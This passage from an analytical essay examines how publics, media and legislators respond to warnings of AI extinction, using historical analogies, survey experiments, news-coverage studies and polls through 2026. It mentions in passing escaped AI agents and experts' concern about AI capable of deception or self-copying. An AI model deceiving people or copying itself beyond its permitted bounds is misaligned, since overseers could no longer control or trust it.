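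Ehrlich's mistake was to extend a trend without allowing for how people would respond. Some warnings about AI may repeat this mistake by assuming that systems will become more capable while safety research and regulation hardly improve. But Ehrlich was certain, and many people who warn about AI are not. If Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years at a little over 10% and humanity has survived in 2036, his forecast won't have been refuted as Ehrlich's was, but it won't have been confirmed either, which is why critics find such forecasts unsatisfying.

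The year-2000 problem arose because programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory. A computer might read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or shut down a machine. The consultant Peter de Jager warned the industry in a 1993 article called "Doomsday 2000". Managers had more immediate uses for their budgets, but they eventually paid for repairs. The work cost an estimated hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

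People still disagree about why there were so few failures. Sceptics point out that some countries, such as Italy, spent much less on preparations and also had few failures. Defenders of the effort reply that programmers found and repaired many real faults, and that countries that started late could use software others had already fixed. Both accounts could be partly true, since the faults could have been real and the talk of collapse excessive. Either way, the problem had advantages that AI safety lacks, because everyone knew the deadline and engineers could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward.

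### Which warnings people remember

A warning can have four outcomes, and people remember some of them much better than others.

| | People acted on the warning | People mostly ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger was real** | Disaster doesn't come, and some people later call it a false alarm (ozone) | Disaster comes, and the warning becomes famous (the Titanic) |
| **The danger was not real, or much smaller** | People remember the cost, if anything | Almost everyone forgets, unless the person who gave the warning was famous |

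The year-2000 problem belongs in the left-hand column, but nobody can be certain which row it fits. Some people doubt even the threat to the ozone layer. In *Doomsday Déjà vu*, written for a think tank that opposes regulation, Ben Lieberman claims that the threat was greatly exaggerated and that the treaty should serve as a cautionary tale. Because governments phased out the chemicals, he can't show what would have happened if their use had continued.

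Looking only at warnings that came before disasters gives a distorted picture. Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings, 20 of which are true, and people ignore 80% of them, true and false alike. A historian who studies the 20 real dangers will find that people ignored 16 of the warnings, and may conclude that people can't face the truth. But people also ignored 784 of the 980 false warnings, which is the same rate. If all we know about a new warning is that people are ignoring it, its chance of being true is 16 in 800, or 2%.

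The list in Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter can show that people sometimes ignore true warnings, but not that being ignored makes a warning more likely to be true. Shariatmadari's list shows that predictions of doom often fail, which is weak evidence about the next one. He acknowledges this, writing that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and a "serial doom-monger" and still be right.

No list of past warnings of human extinction can include one that came true, because nobody would be left to write it. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* recalls a lifetime of such warnings, from school drills for nuclear war to nuclear winter and then climate change. Its writer is sceptical but doesn't think that failed prophecies justify dismissing this one. Humanity's survival is some evidence that the earlier dangers were not overwhelming, but it is weak evidence of whether nuclear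 war was never likely or people were lucky to avoid it.

The Dossier complains that alarmists have made their prophecy impossible to refute, since any disaster proves them right, and if none happens, they can say they acted in time or that it is still coming. This fairly describes how people can misuse the left-hand column of the table. The article then says that the central claim about AI can be tested now, and tests it by asking whether AI has raised unemployment. It quotes a warning of extinction but answers it with job figures, which have no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

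### What separated the warnings that people heeded

The cases differ in many ways, so any list of features that led to action is tentative, but three features seem to matter.

| | Harm people already understood | Remedy | Whether one country or company could protect itself | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Skin cancer | Substitutes for CFCs | Partly, and the US expected to gain by acting alone | Nearly eliminated the chemicals |
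| Year 2000 | Failed payments and services | Repairs that engineers could test | Largely | Repaired the systems before the deadline |
| Climate change, to the Kyoto treaty | Heat and drought, though hard to blame on warming | Using less fossil fuel, at a high expected cost | No | Signed a treaty that the US rejected |
| Superintelligence | None quite like it | Not building it, or solving alignment | No, if somebody else builds it | Undecided |

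The table leaves out how much people feared the outcome, because fear doesn't separate the warnings people acted on from the others well. Skin cancer is a smaller threat than the worst effects of climate change, and the year-2000 problem threatened far fewer lives than either. People acted when the remedy was affordable and whoever paid for it also benefited.

On this evidence, superintelligence looks more like climate change than ozone depletion, except in its incentives. A country that burns coal gets richer while others share the damage. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a country that builds a superintelligence gains nothing, because its own people die too, and it would be better off stopping even if its rivals did not. That incentive only affects leaders who already believe the warning. Leaders who think a superintelligence would probably obey them have a strong reason to race to build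 one.

A shock can also help, but only if people have prepared for it, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website. They say COVID-19 should have led to a ban on the riskiest experiments that make viruses more dangerous, since nobody could rule out a laboratory accident as the cause. No such ban had followed by August 2025. They contrast this with the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States invaded Iraq, as some American officials had already wanted to do. The ozone hole fits their argument better than either example, because the Vienna agreement was already in place when the hole was reported. In 2025 they described the world's reaction to early signs of dangerous AI behaviour as a collective shrug. That was less true after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when some companies paused training,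 but governments still had no treaty ready to strengthen.

The history of the ozone layer also complicates the complaint about redirection. Talking about skin cancer, the nearer and more familiar harm, helped protect the whole atmosphere because phasing out CFCs addressed both problems. Talking about job losses could similarly help prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence only if the two problems had a common remedy. A halt to all AI development would address both, but a politician worried mainly about unemployment might vote for retraining programmes instead and consider the problem solved.

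## Whether talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms

Max Tegmark thinks people can discuss extinction without neglecting the harms that AI is causing now, while Timnit Gebru's group thinks the discussion draws attention away from those harms. If Gebru's group is right, a journalist who answers a warning of extinction with a question about biased software is restoring some of the attention that present harms have lost, whereas in Tegmark's view they haven't lost any.

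### What people said after reading the headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, dividing participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the last read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

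Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits on up to three measures:

- **Capability:** how likely it is that AI will cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the problem is to occur within ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant it would be if it did occur.

In February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans about capability (Study 1). They realised that this question might mix up a harm's likelihood with its impact, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about each separately. In June, they asked another 4,800 Americans all three questions (Study 3).

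The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing. A P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance, and with that many, three or four P values would probably fall below 0.05 by luck. The adjusted P values allow for this.

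| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
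| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not make present harms seem less likely. If anything, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, perhaps because the headlines made AI seem more powerful in general.

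The only fall was in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms lower. The distraction argument predicts this, since a biased algorithm may look minor next to the end of humanity. The result only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants and asked them to rate every statement in each category instead of one chosen at random. The published figures for Study 3 imply a 95% range for the change of very roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small fall is still possible, but one as large as Study 2's looks unlikely.

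Whichever headlines they read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, and more capable of causing them. They were most concerned about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. However, they rated the impact of both kinds of harm about the same. Taken literally, these ratings mean they thought a threat to humanity's survival would be no more significant than bias or unemployment. Some may have given both a high score because a ten-point scale leaves little room to rate one as thousands of times worse.

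So the ratings don't show which problem people think deserves more effort. Someone can think job losses are far more likely than extinction and still want governments to work on extinction first.

Hoes does not seem to have hoped to vindicate people who warn of extinction. She announced the result on social media by saying that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, found the phrase obnoxious but noted that any bias it revealed would have favored the opposite result.

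### What one reading can't show

Participants saw five headlines once and then answered the questions. The experiments measured short-term effects on individuals who had signed up for paid surveys. They don't show what months of alarming coverage would do.

The distraction argument is mostly about editors and legislators, who have to choose between subjects. The group that saw the extinction headlines faced no such choice, since nobody in it lost an article about bias to make room for one about superintelligence.

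The questionnaire may also have hidden an effect. A person who has forgotten about biased hiring software will remember it when a researcher asks how likely it is. During the pandemic, people paid much less attention to climate change but mostly said they were as concerned as before. An experiment that measures only stated concern would miss a similar drop in attention to AI's present harms. A better experiment would ask people what worries them about AI before showing them any list.

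In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, a more careful claim than the title of her article makes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, accepts the result for individuals but considers the question open for institutions, including how they set agendas, fund research and regulate. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

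### News coverage

Reporters wrote more about AI's dangers after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and that explicit warnings became about three times as common. But more of the later articles mentioned "AI risks" without specifying which, so we can't tell from these figures whether coverage of one kind of danger displaced coverage of another.

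Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, classified 74 opinion articles about AI published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. They judged 31 to be mainly about short-term risks, 11 to be about long-term or existential risks and 32 to have no central argument about risk. After ChatGPT's release, the number of articles about short-term risks grew most. The number about long-term risks grew more modestly, although Tegmark, who is Swedish, was prominent in the debate.

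We would expect the opposite if talk of extinction had taken over the opinion pages. However, the sample is small, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risks. The articles may also have influenced each other. On 18 February 2023 Göteborgs-Posten printed one that accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it printed another, whose title translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". If the second was a reply to the first, a warning of catastrophe had prompted an article about present harms. Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the second article, was also on the study team, so another member classified it.

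*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is a much larger study, covering 27 countries. It used a language model to find and classify 16,312 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that reported negative effects of AI. An article could belong to several categories.

| Risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Economic risks, including job losses | 25.3% |
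| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Even if every article that mentioned existential risk had replaced one about a present harm, about one in 14 articles about present harms would have been lost. The loss could still matter if the articles about extinction were on the front page and the others were not. Allaham and colleagues don't compare periods, so they can't rule out that a surge of articles about extinction in the spring of 2023 displaced other subjects for a few weeks. They could not retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, and their model made a fair number of mistakes. But economic risks appeared more than three times as often as existential ones, so even large errors would not make extinction the most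 common risk.

Later evidence also suggests that coverage of present harms has kept growing. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that found more reporting on synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, fraud and disruption to jobs. But those harms have also grown, and nobody knows how much more coverage they would have had without talk of superintelligence.

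### What people searched for

Google searches allow a rough comparison of interest before and after the spring of 2023, when the release of GPT-4, the open letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement came within about ten weeks. Later that year, people searched more for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and several organisations that work on present harms than they had between ChatGPT's release and that spring. Interest in existential risk fell back.

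Interest in AI was rising generally, which would increase all these searches. One statistical model of search data since January 2022 was designed to remove this effect. By its estimates, interest in existential risk increased searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, but reduced searches for copyright and, very slightly, for AI ethics. For most of the other topics, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero.

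These estimates are weak evidence because the model assumes that, apart from general interest in AI, no outside event affects searches for both extinction and the other topic. A single television programme that discussed both would break this assumption. Copyright is also a much broader subject than AI, so searches for it may have nothing to do with AI. People who look up Bender may want to read her attack on predictions of doom, in which case the argument about extinction has brought her readers who may not be interested in biased software. The same applies to the Twitter followers that she and other critics gained more quickly during those months.

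### Legislators' time and donors' money

The British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is some of the better evidence that talk of extinction can crowd out other subjects. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, while democracy, civil rights and fairness shared the fourth. The organisers had said beforehand that existing national and international processes were better suited to dealing with bias and misinformation. That is a reasonable way to plan a summit if those issues are being dealt with elsewhere.

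In the United States, politicians were addressing present harms in 2023, at least on paper. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had complained that October that talk of hypothetical harms diverted resources and legislators' attention. When President Biden issued his executive order on AI at the end of the month, she called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress from both parties also introduced bills that year on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference, though introducing a bill takes much less effort than passing one.

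Since then, legislators have paid more attention to catastrophe. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes two American state laws, both signed in 2025. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act requires similar plans covering misuse and loss of control. These laws weaken one reply to the distraction argument, in which Swoboda and colleagues cited Gavin Newsom's veto of an earlier California bill as evidence that politicians were not putting future risks first. But neither law is evidence that a bill about present harms failed to pass as a result.

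Talk of AI's benefits may take more of politicians' time away from present harms than talk of extinction does. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined American state committees on AI and found that they mentioned privacy, misuse, overreliance and job losses, but discussed risks in far less depth than benefits. If that is typical, people who want legislators to hear more about biased software would gain more from shortening presentations about chatbots and medical diagnosis than from silencing those who warn of extinction.

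In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million for three years. In August 2023, after several months of headlines about extinction, it gave another $1.1 million for two years, which raised the yearly amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies said they would spend more than $200 million on efforts focused on present harms.

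These grants make a sudden collapse in funding implausible, but they went from a few donors to a few well-known groups. A foundation can take a year to decide on a grant, so some of these may have been under consideration before the spring of 2023. The groups might also have received more without the talk of extinction. To test that, someone would have to follow many donors for several years and see whether those who began to fund work on catastrophe cut their other spending on AI, cut something unrelated, or spent more in total.

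### Does talk of jobs lower concern about extinction?

Almost all of this research is about whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms. The reverse effect matters more to people who complain of redirection, because they think questions about jobs prevent audiences from taking extinction seriously.

Hoes and Gilardi's data could give a first answer to whether reading about present harms lowers concern about extinction. One group in their experiment read headlines only about present harms, another read nothing, and both then rated existential risks. But the article reports effects only for the extinction headlines. No other published experiment seems to test the question directly. The data are public, so another researcher could compare the two groups.

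In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a survey of 1,063 people, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about jobs and children were more persuasive than messages about existential risk. This does not establish whether a persuasive message about jobs raises concern about extinction, lowers it or has no effect on it.

News about present harms could reduce concern about extinction even if news about extinction doesn't reduce concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found that people's ratings of the two kinds of risk formed separate groups, so the ratings needn't move together. The two kinds of news may also change how people see AI in different ways. News about extinction makes AI seem powerful, which could make every danger seem more likely. News about a program that can't recognise dark-skinned faces makes AI seem incompetent, and a reader might conclude that it will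 never outwit humanity. News about job losses, however, makes AI seem capable. If so, questions about bias would lower concern about extinction and questions about jobs would raise it, and an experiment that combined them could find no effect because the two cancelled out.

Redirection can also affect how seriously an audience takes a warning. When Senator Blumenthal suggested that Sam Altman's warning might have been about jobs, viewers heard the warning and then saw how a powerful person interpreted it. They might have concluded that nobody in the room thought extinction was a serious possibility. Experiments with headlines can't measure this effect, because participants read the headlines without seeing anyone respond to them.

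### How to find out

A better experiment would send several thousand people a short weekly AI newsletter for three months, with the same number of stories in every issue. One group would get a mix of stories about present harms and ordinary technology news. For other groups, stories about extinction would replace either the ordinary news or the stories about harms. Comparing these groups would separate the effect of reading about extinction from the effect of no longer reading about bias or jobs. Further groups would start with stories about extinction, some of which would be replaced by stories about either jobs or bias, to test whether reading about present harms draws concern away from extinction.

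Every few weeks, the researchers would ask participants what worried them about AI, without suggesting any answers, and only then ask them to rate particular dangers. They could also give each participant a small sum to divide between a charity that helps victims of present harms and one that works to prevent catastrophe, with the option of keeping some. Giving more to one charity by keeping less would show extra concern, while giving more to it by taking from the other charity would show displacement, in which attention to one danger reduces concern about another.

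Researchers can't assign newspapers or parliaments to groups in this way, but they can study what happens after unexpected events. Jacob Coxon's resignation, for example, increased coverage of extinction at a time unrelated to news about bias or layoffs. A researcher could compare the number of articles about present harms in the following weeks with the number expected from earlier trends. The number matters more than the share of coverage, because extra articles about extinction lower the share even if editors cut nothing. The study would need a dozen or more such events, since a big layoff in the same week as a single resignation could hide the effect.

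The same method could work for laws. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a collection of more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents about AI, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative has scored for how thoroughly they cover 24 kinds of risk. If researchers added the date of each document, they could check whether documents covered discrimination less thoroughly after legislators began to write about loss of control. They would also have to count the bills that never passed, because the effects of a distracted legislature would appear mainly in those bills.

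A simpler experiment could test the effect of redirection itself. Participants would watch an interview in which a scientist predicts that AI may end humanity. In one version the interviewer asks how it would happen, in another she asks which jobs will disappear, and in a third she laughs and changes the subject. The scientist's warning would be identical in all three, so any difference in how seriously viewers took it would come from the interviewer's response. If the question about jobs undermined the warning as much as the laughter did, people who warn of extinction would have good reason to object to the question, even when it is asked in good faith.

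## Whether the public in fact looks away

In several American polls taken in the three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, most respondents said they were worried about AI. Comparing the public to the crowds in *Don't Look Up* assumes instead that most people hear the warning about AI and don't care.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*.

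Earlier in the month Politico had commissioned a poll from Public First, a London research firm. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of Americans think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% see a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) adds the three groups together. But the question was about the size of the risk, and someone who calls it moderate may not be afraid of it.

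Other pollsters asked about related subjects. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey on whether AI might harm people on its own. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey for The Economist. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (August 2026) covers jobs.

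| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | How AI will affect the number of US jobs over 20 years | 71% fewer, 5% more |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | Whether they worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, or that people will use it to harm others | Most worry about the first, and even more about the second |
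| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | – | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

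Only Politico and Quinnipiac asked about the end of humanity. The Reuters/Ipsos figure is also 73%, but that poll asked about "serious harm to society," which could mean fraud or unemployment.

Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that across the six countries, including the United States, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk. An average of 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, so Americans were unusually likely to choose the most extreme answer.

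The Politico poll also covered one of the critics' main arguments, that AI executives warn of extinction to make their products look powerful. About half of Americans thought the executives sincerely believed their warnings, and 26% called the warnings marketing, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people evidently distrust the executives but still think they mean this warning.

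### Extinction compared with jobs and misuse

Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. More people chose humans, by 52% to 33%, and CBS found the same order. This suggests that the usual warning about superintelligence, in which the machine itself is the enemy, describes the danger that fewer people have in mind. The results don't show that people prefer to think about smaller harms, since a terrorist who designed a virus with AI might kill more people than a rogue program.

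When pollsters ask about several dangers separately, usually far fewer people are concerned about extinction than about nearer harms. In June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 16% of Americans were very concerned about AI ending the human race, while 63% were very concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes and 50% about people becoming more dependent on technology. *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports a YouGov survey about technology in general, in which 41% were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 84% who were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy.

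Expectations of job losses are high and rising. Pew's 71% was up from 64% in 2024, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that the share of Americans who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. But these are predictions about the country rather than about people's own jobs. In the June 2025 survey, 35% of American workers were concerned that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours, while 43% of all Americans were concerned that it would end the human race.

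So more people worried about extinction than about their own work, at least in that survey. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that people turn to jobs because jobs feel close. A worker's own job should feel closest, yet most workers weren't worried about theirs. People who respond to a warning of extinction by asking about jobs may be thinking of their children's jobs or other people's.

### How the question changes the answer

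In an August 2023 YouGov poll of registered voters, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race (WIOD, *Poll*, 2023). When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults that November how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", only 43% were very or somewhat concerned.

Public opinion probably hadn't changed that much in three months. A person can agree that AI could someday pose a threat without being concerned about it. Quinnipiac's 2026 wording, that future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, is closer to the August question. So its 73% is poor evidence of a surge since 2023, when about as many voters gave a similar answer. Comparing it with YouGov's 43% would make it look as if concern had risen by 30 points.

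Smaller changes in wording seem to matter less. YouGov's first survey on extinction, in April 2023, came after questions about a pause in AI development that mentioned fears of profound risks. YouGov then repeated the survey without that introduction and reworded it so that it no longer assumed that AI could end humanity. Ten per cent said this was impossible, but 46% were still very or somewhat concerned, the same share as before.

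The word "concerned" is ambiguous. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may say he is very concerned because it would be terrible, or not concerned because it probably won't happen. Asking how likely extinction is avoids that problem but may produce careless answers. When researchers put a trick question in an opt-in online survey in 2022, 12% of adults under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Some of the 17% who told Public First that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity may also have answered without much thought.

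Some polls compare concern about AI with concern about other dangers. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and AI came fifth by the share who were at least somewhat concerned. In Britain, YouGov (2023) has asked people to choose up to three of the most likely causes. Only 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, and the 2023 survey recorded a sudden ten-point rise. Even after that rise, far fewer Britons chose AI than would probably have said they were concerned if asked about AI alone.

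The answers also depend on which options a poll offers. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI improves, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. That leaves at most 26% for everything else. A poll that offered two kinds of catastrophe and only one option about electricity might have got a very different result.

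Answers to policy questions can also depend on the options offered. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing seem to prefer a milder option when one is offered.

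### Concerned, but about other things first

None of these questions measures salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind without prompting. Pollsters can gauge it by asking people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list.

For AI, a poll by The Argument, an American magazine, comes closest to answering this question. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Just 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The poll took place between 29 May and 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation.

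About 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and a quarter of all voters thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. Only about 2% of voters, then, both expected extinction and named AI, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected it. That is hardly more than the 6% of all voters who named AI. Rounding could move the true proportion a little either way, but believing in the danger seems to have made almost no difference to whether people considered AI a leading issue.

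The headline says these voters "don't care", which goes too far. There are several ways to think extinction likely and still put something else first:

- **Limited choices.** A voter can be very concerned about ten problems but can name only two of them. Saying that AI is worrying costs nothing, while naming it means leaving out prices or healthcare.
- **No deadline.** The poll's "likely" has no date attached. Someone who expects AI to end humanity in 200 years can reasonably vote on this year's rent.
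- **No obvious remedy.** People may take an "issue" to mean something that candidates disagree about and could do something about. Until recently few candidates talked about superintelligence.
- **A belief people have never used.** Someone may sincerely agree that extinction is likely when a pollster raises it, then never think about it when making plans.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs favour something like the last explanation. They argue that the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Their best evidence is that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in manufacturing and software engineering, where workers have already encountered the most AI.

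They also compare AI to abortion. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 showed that the decision would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. Jain expects opinion on AI to shift as suddenly, and Yank-Jacobs worries that this would take a crisis. People who fear a sudden takeover by a superintelligence don't expect a chance to respond afterwards, but a smaller disaster could draw public attention to the danger in time, as the ozone hole did for CFCs.

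Low salience also gives editors a reasonable excuse. If 6% of voters consider AI a top issue, an editor who leads with prices is following the audience. But most people tell pollsters that there is some risk, so editors can't claim that viewers would switch off a discussion of extinction because they don't believe in it. People who warn about AI can't claim that the public is in denial either, since a person in denial should say there is no risk when asked directly.

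### The trend since 2023

YouGov has asked the same question about the end of the human race several times. It first asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, four days after the laughter at the White House (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI?* gives the result from late 2024.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
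| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024, while AI systems became much more capable. This looks like the decline Anthony Downs would have expected after the burst of publicity around GPT-4 and the open letter. By June 2025 most of the decline had reversed, more than a year before Coxon resigned. The later surveys had about 1,100 respondents each, so differences of three or four points may be due to chance, but a ten-point difference is too large for that.

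The latest results differ by ideology. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Politics is a likelier explanation for the gap. If frightening news had been the main cause, it should have alarmed conservatives too, because they heard about the same escaped agents and resignation. Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, and President Trump had rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race. The news may still have worried some conservatives while Trump's position reassured others.

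The split between left and right is fairly new. Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on decision-making, had Americans rate 16 concerns about AI and found that political alignment made no significant difference to their overall concern. Even in September 2026, 17% of people on the left and 17% on the right told Public First that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The two sides differed mainly in the share who saw a significant risk, which was 26% on the left and 17% on the right.

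Coxon's resignation and the executives' calls for a slowdown reached the public. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about the slowdown. But where pollsters had asked the same question before September, the answers changed little. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, a difference that could be due to chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Pew's measure was already flat, with 50% to 52% more concerned than excited about AI every year from 2023 to 2026.

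These questions are about AI in general, so fear of extinction could have risen without changing the answers. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask similar samples the same question about extinction in early September and again two weeks later. September's news probably explains some of the rise in concern among liberals, but not the recovery between 2024 and 2025. It may have done more to get people who already thought AI was dangerous to talk about it than to change what people believed. The figures from 2023 and 2024 are a reason to expect some of the effect to fade.

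### What 272 experts worried about

A survey of specialists suggests that limited knowledge of AI isn't the only reason the public's worries are scattered. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

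The experts rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or some comparable harm that is hard to count, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts expected the most severe harm from five risks:

- AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or the ability to copy itself
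- competition between developers or countries
- weapons and cyberattacks
- the concentration of power
- false information

Dangerous capabilities and competition tied for first, with an average severity of 3.49. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, and from competition at 16.6%. The dangerous capabilities category comes closest to the warnings of Coxon and Roman Yampolskiy, but it also covers people who use those capabilities deliberately. A separate risk, that AI will pursue goals in conflict with ours, did not make the top five.

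The experts then assumed that governments and companies had taken practical precautions. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. By this measure, a senator who asks about jobs is asking about one of the five risks the experts expect to be hardest to contain.

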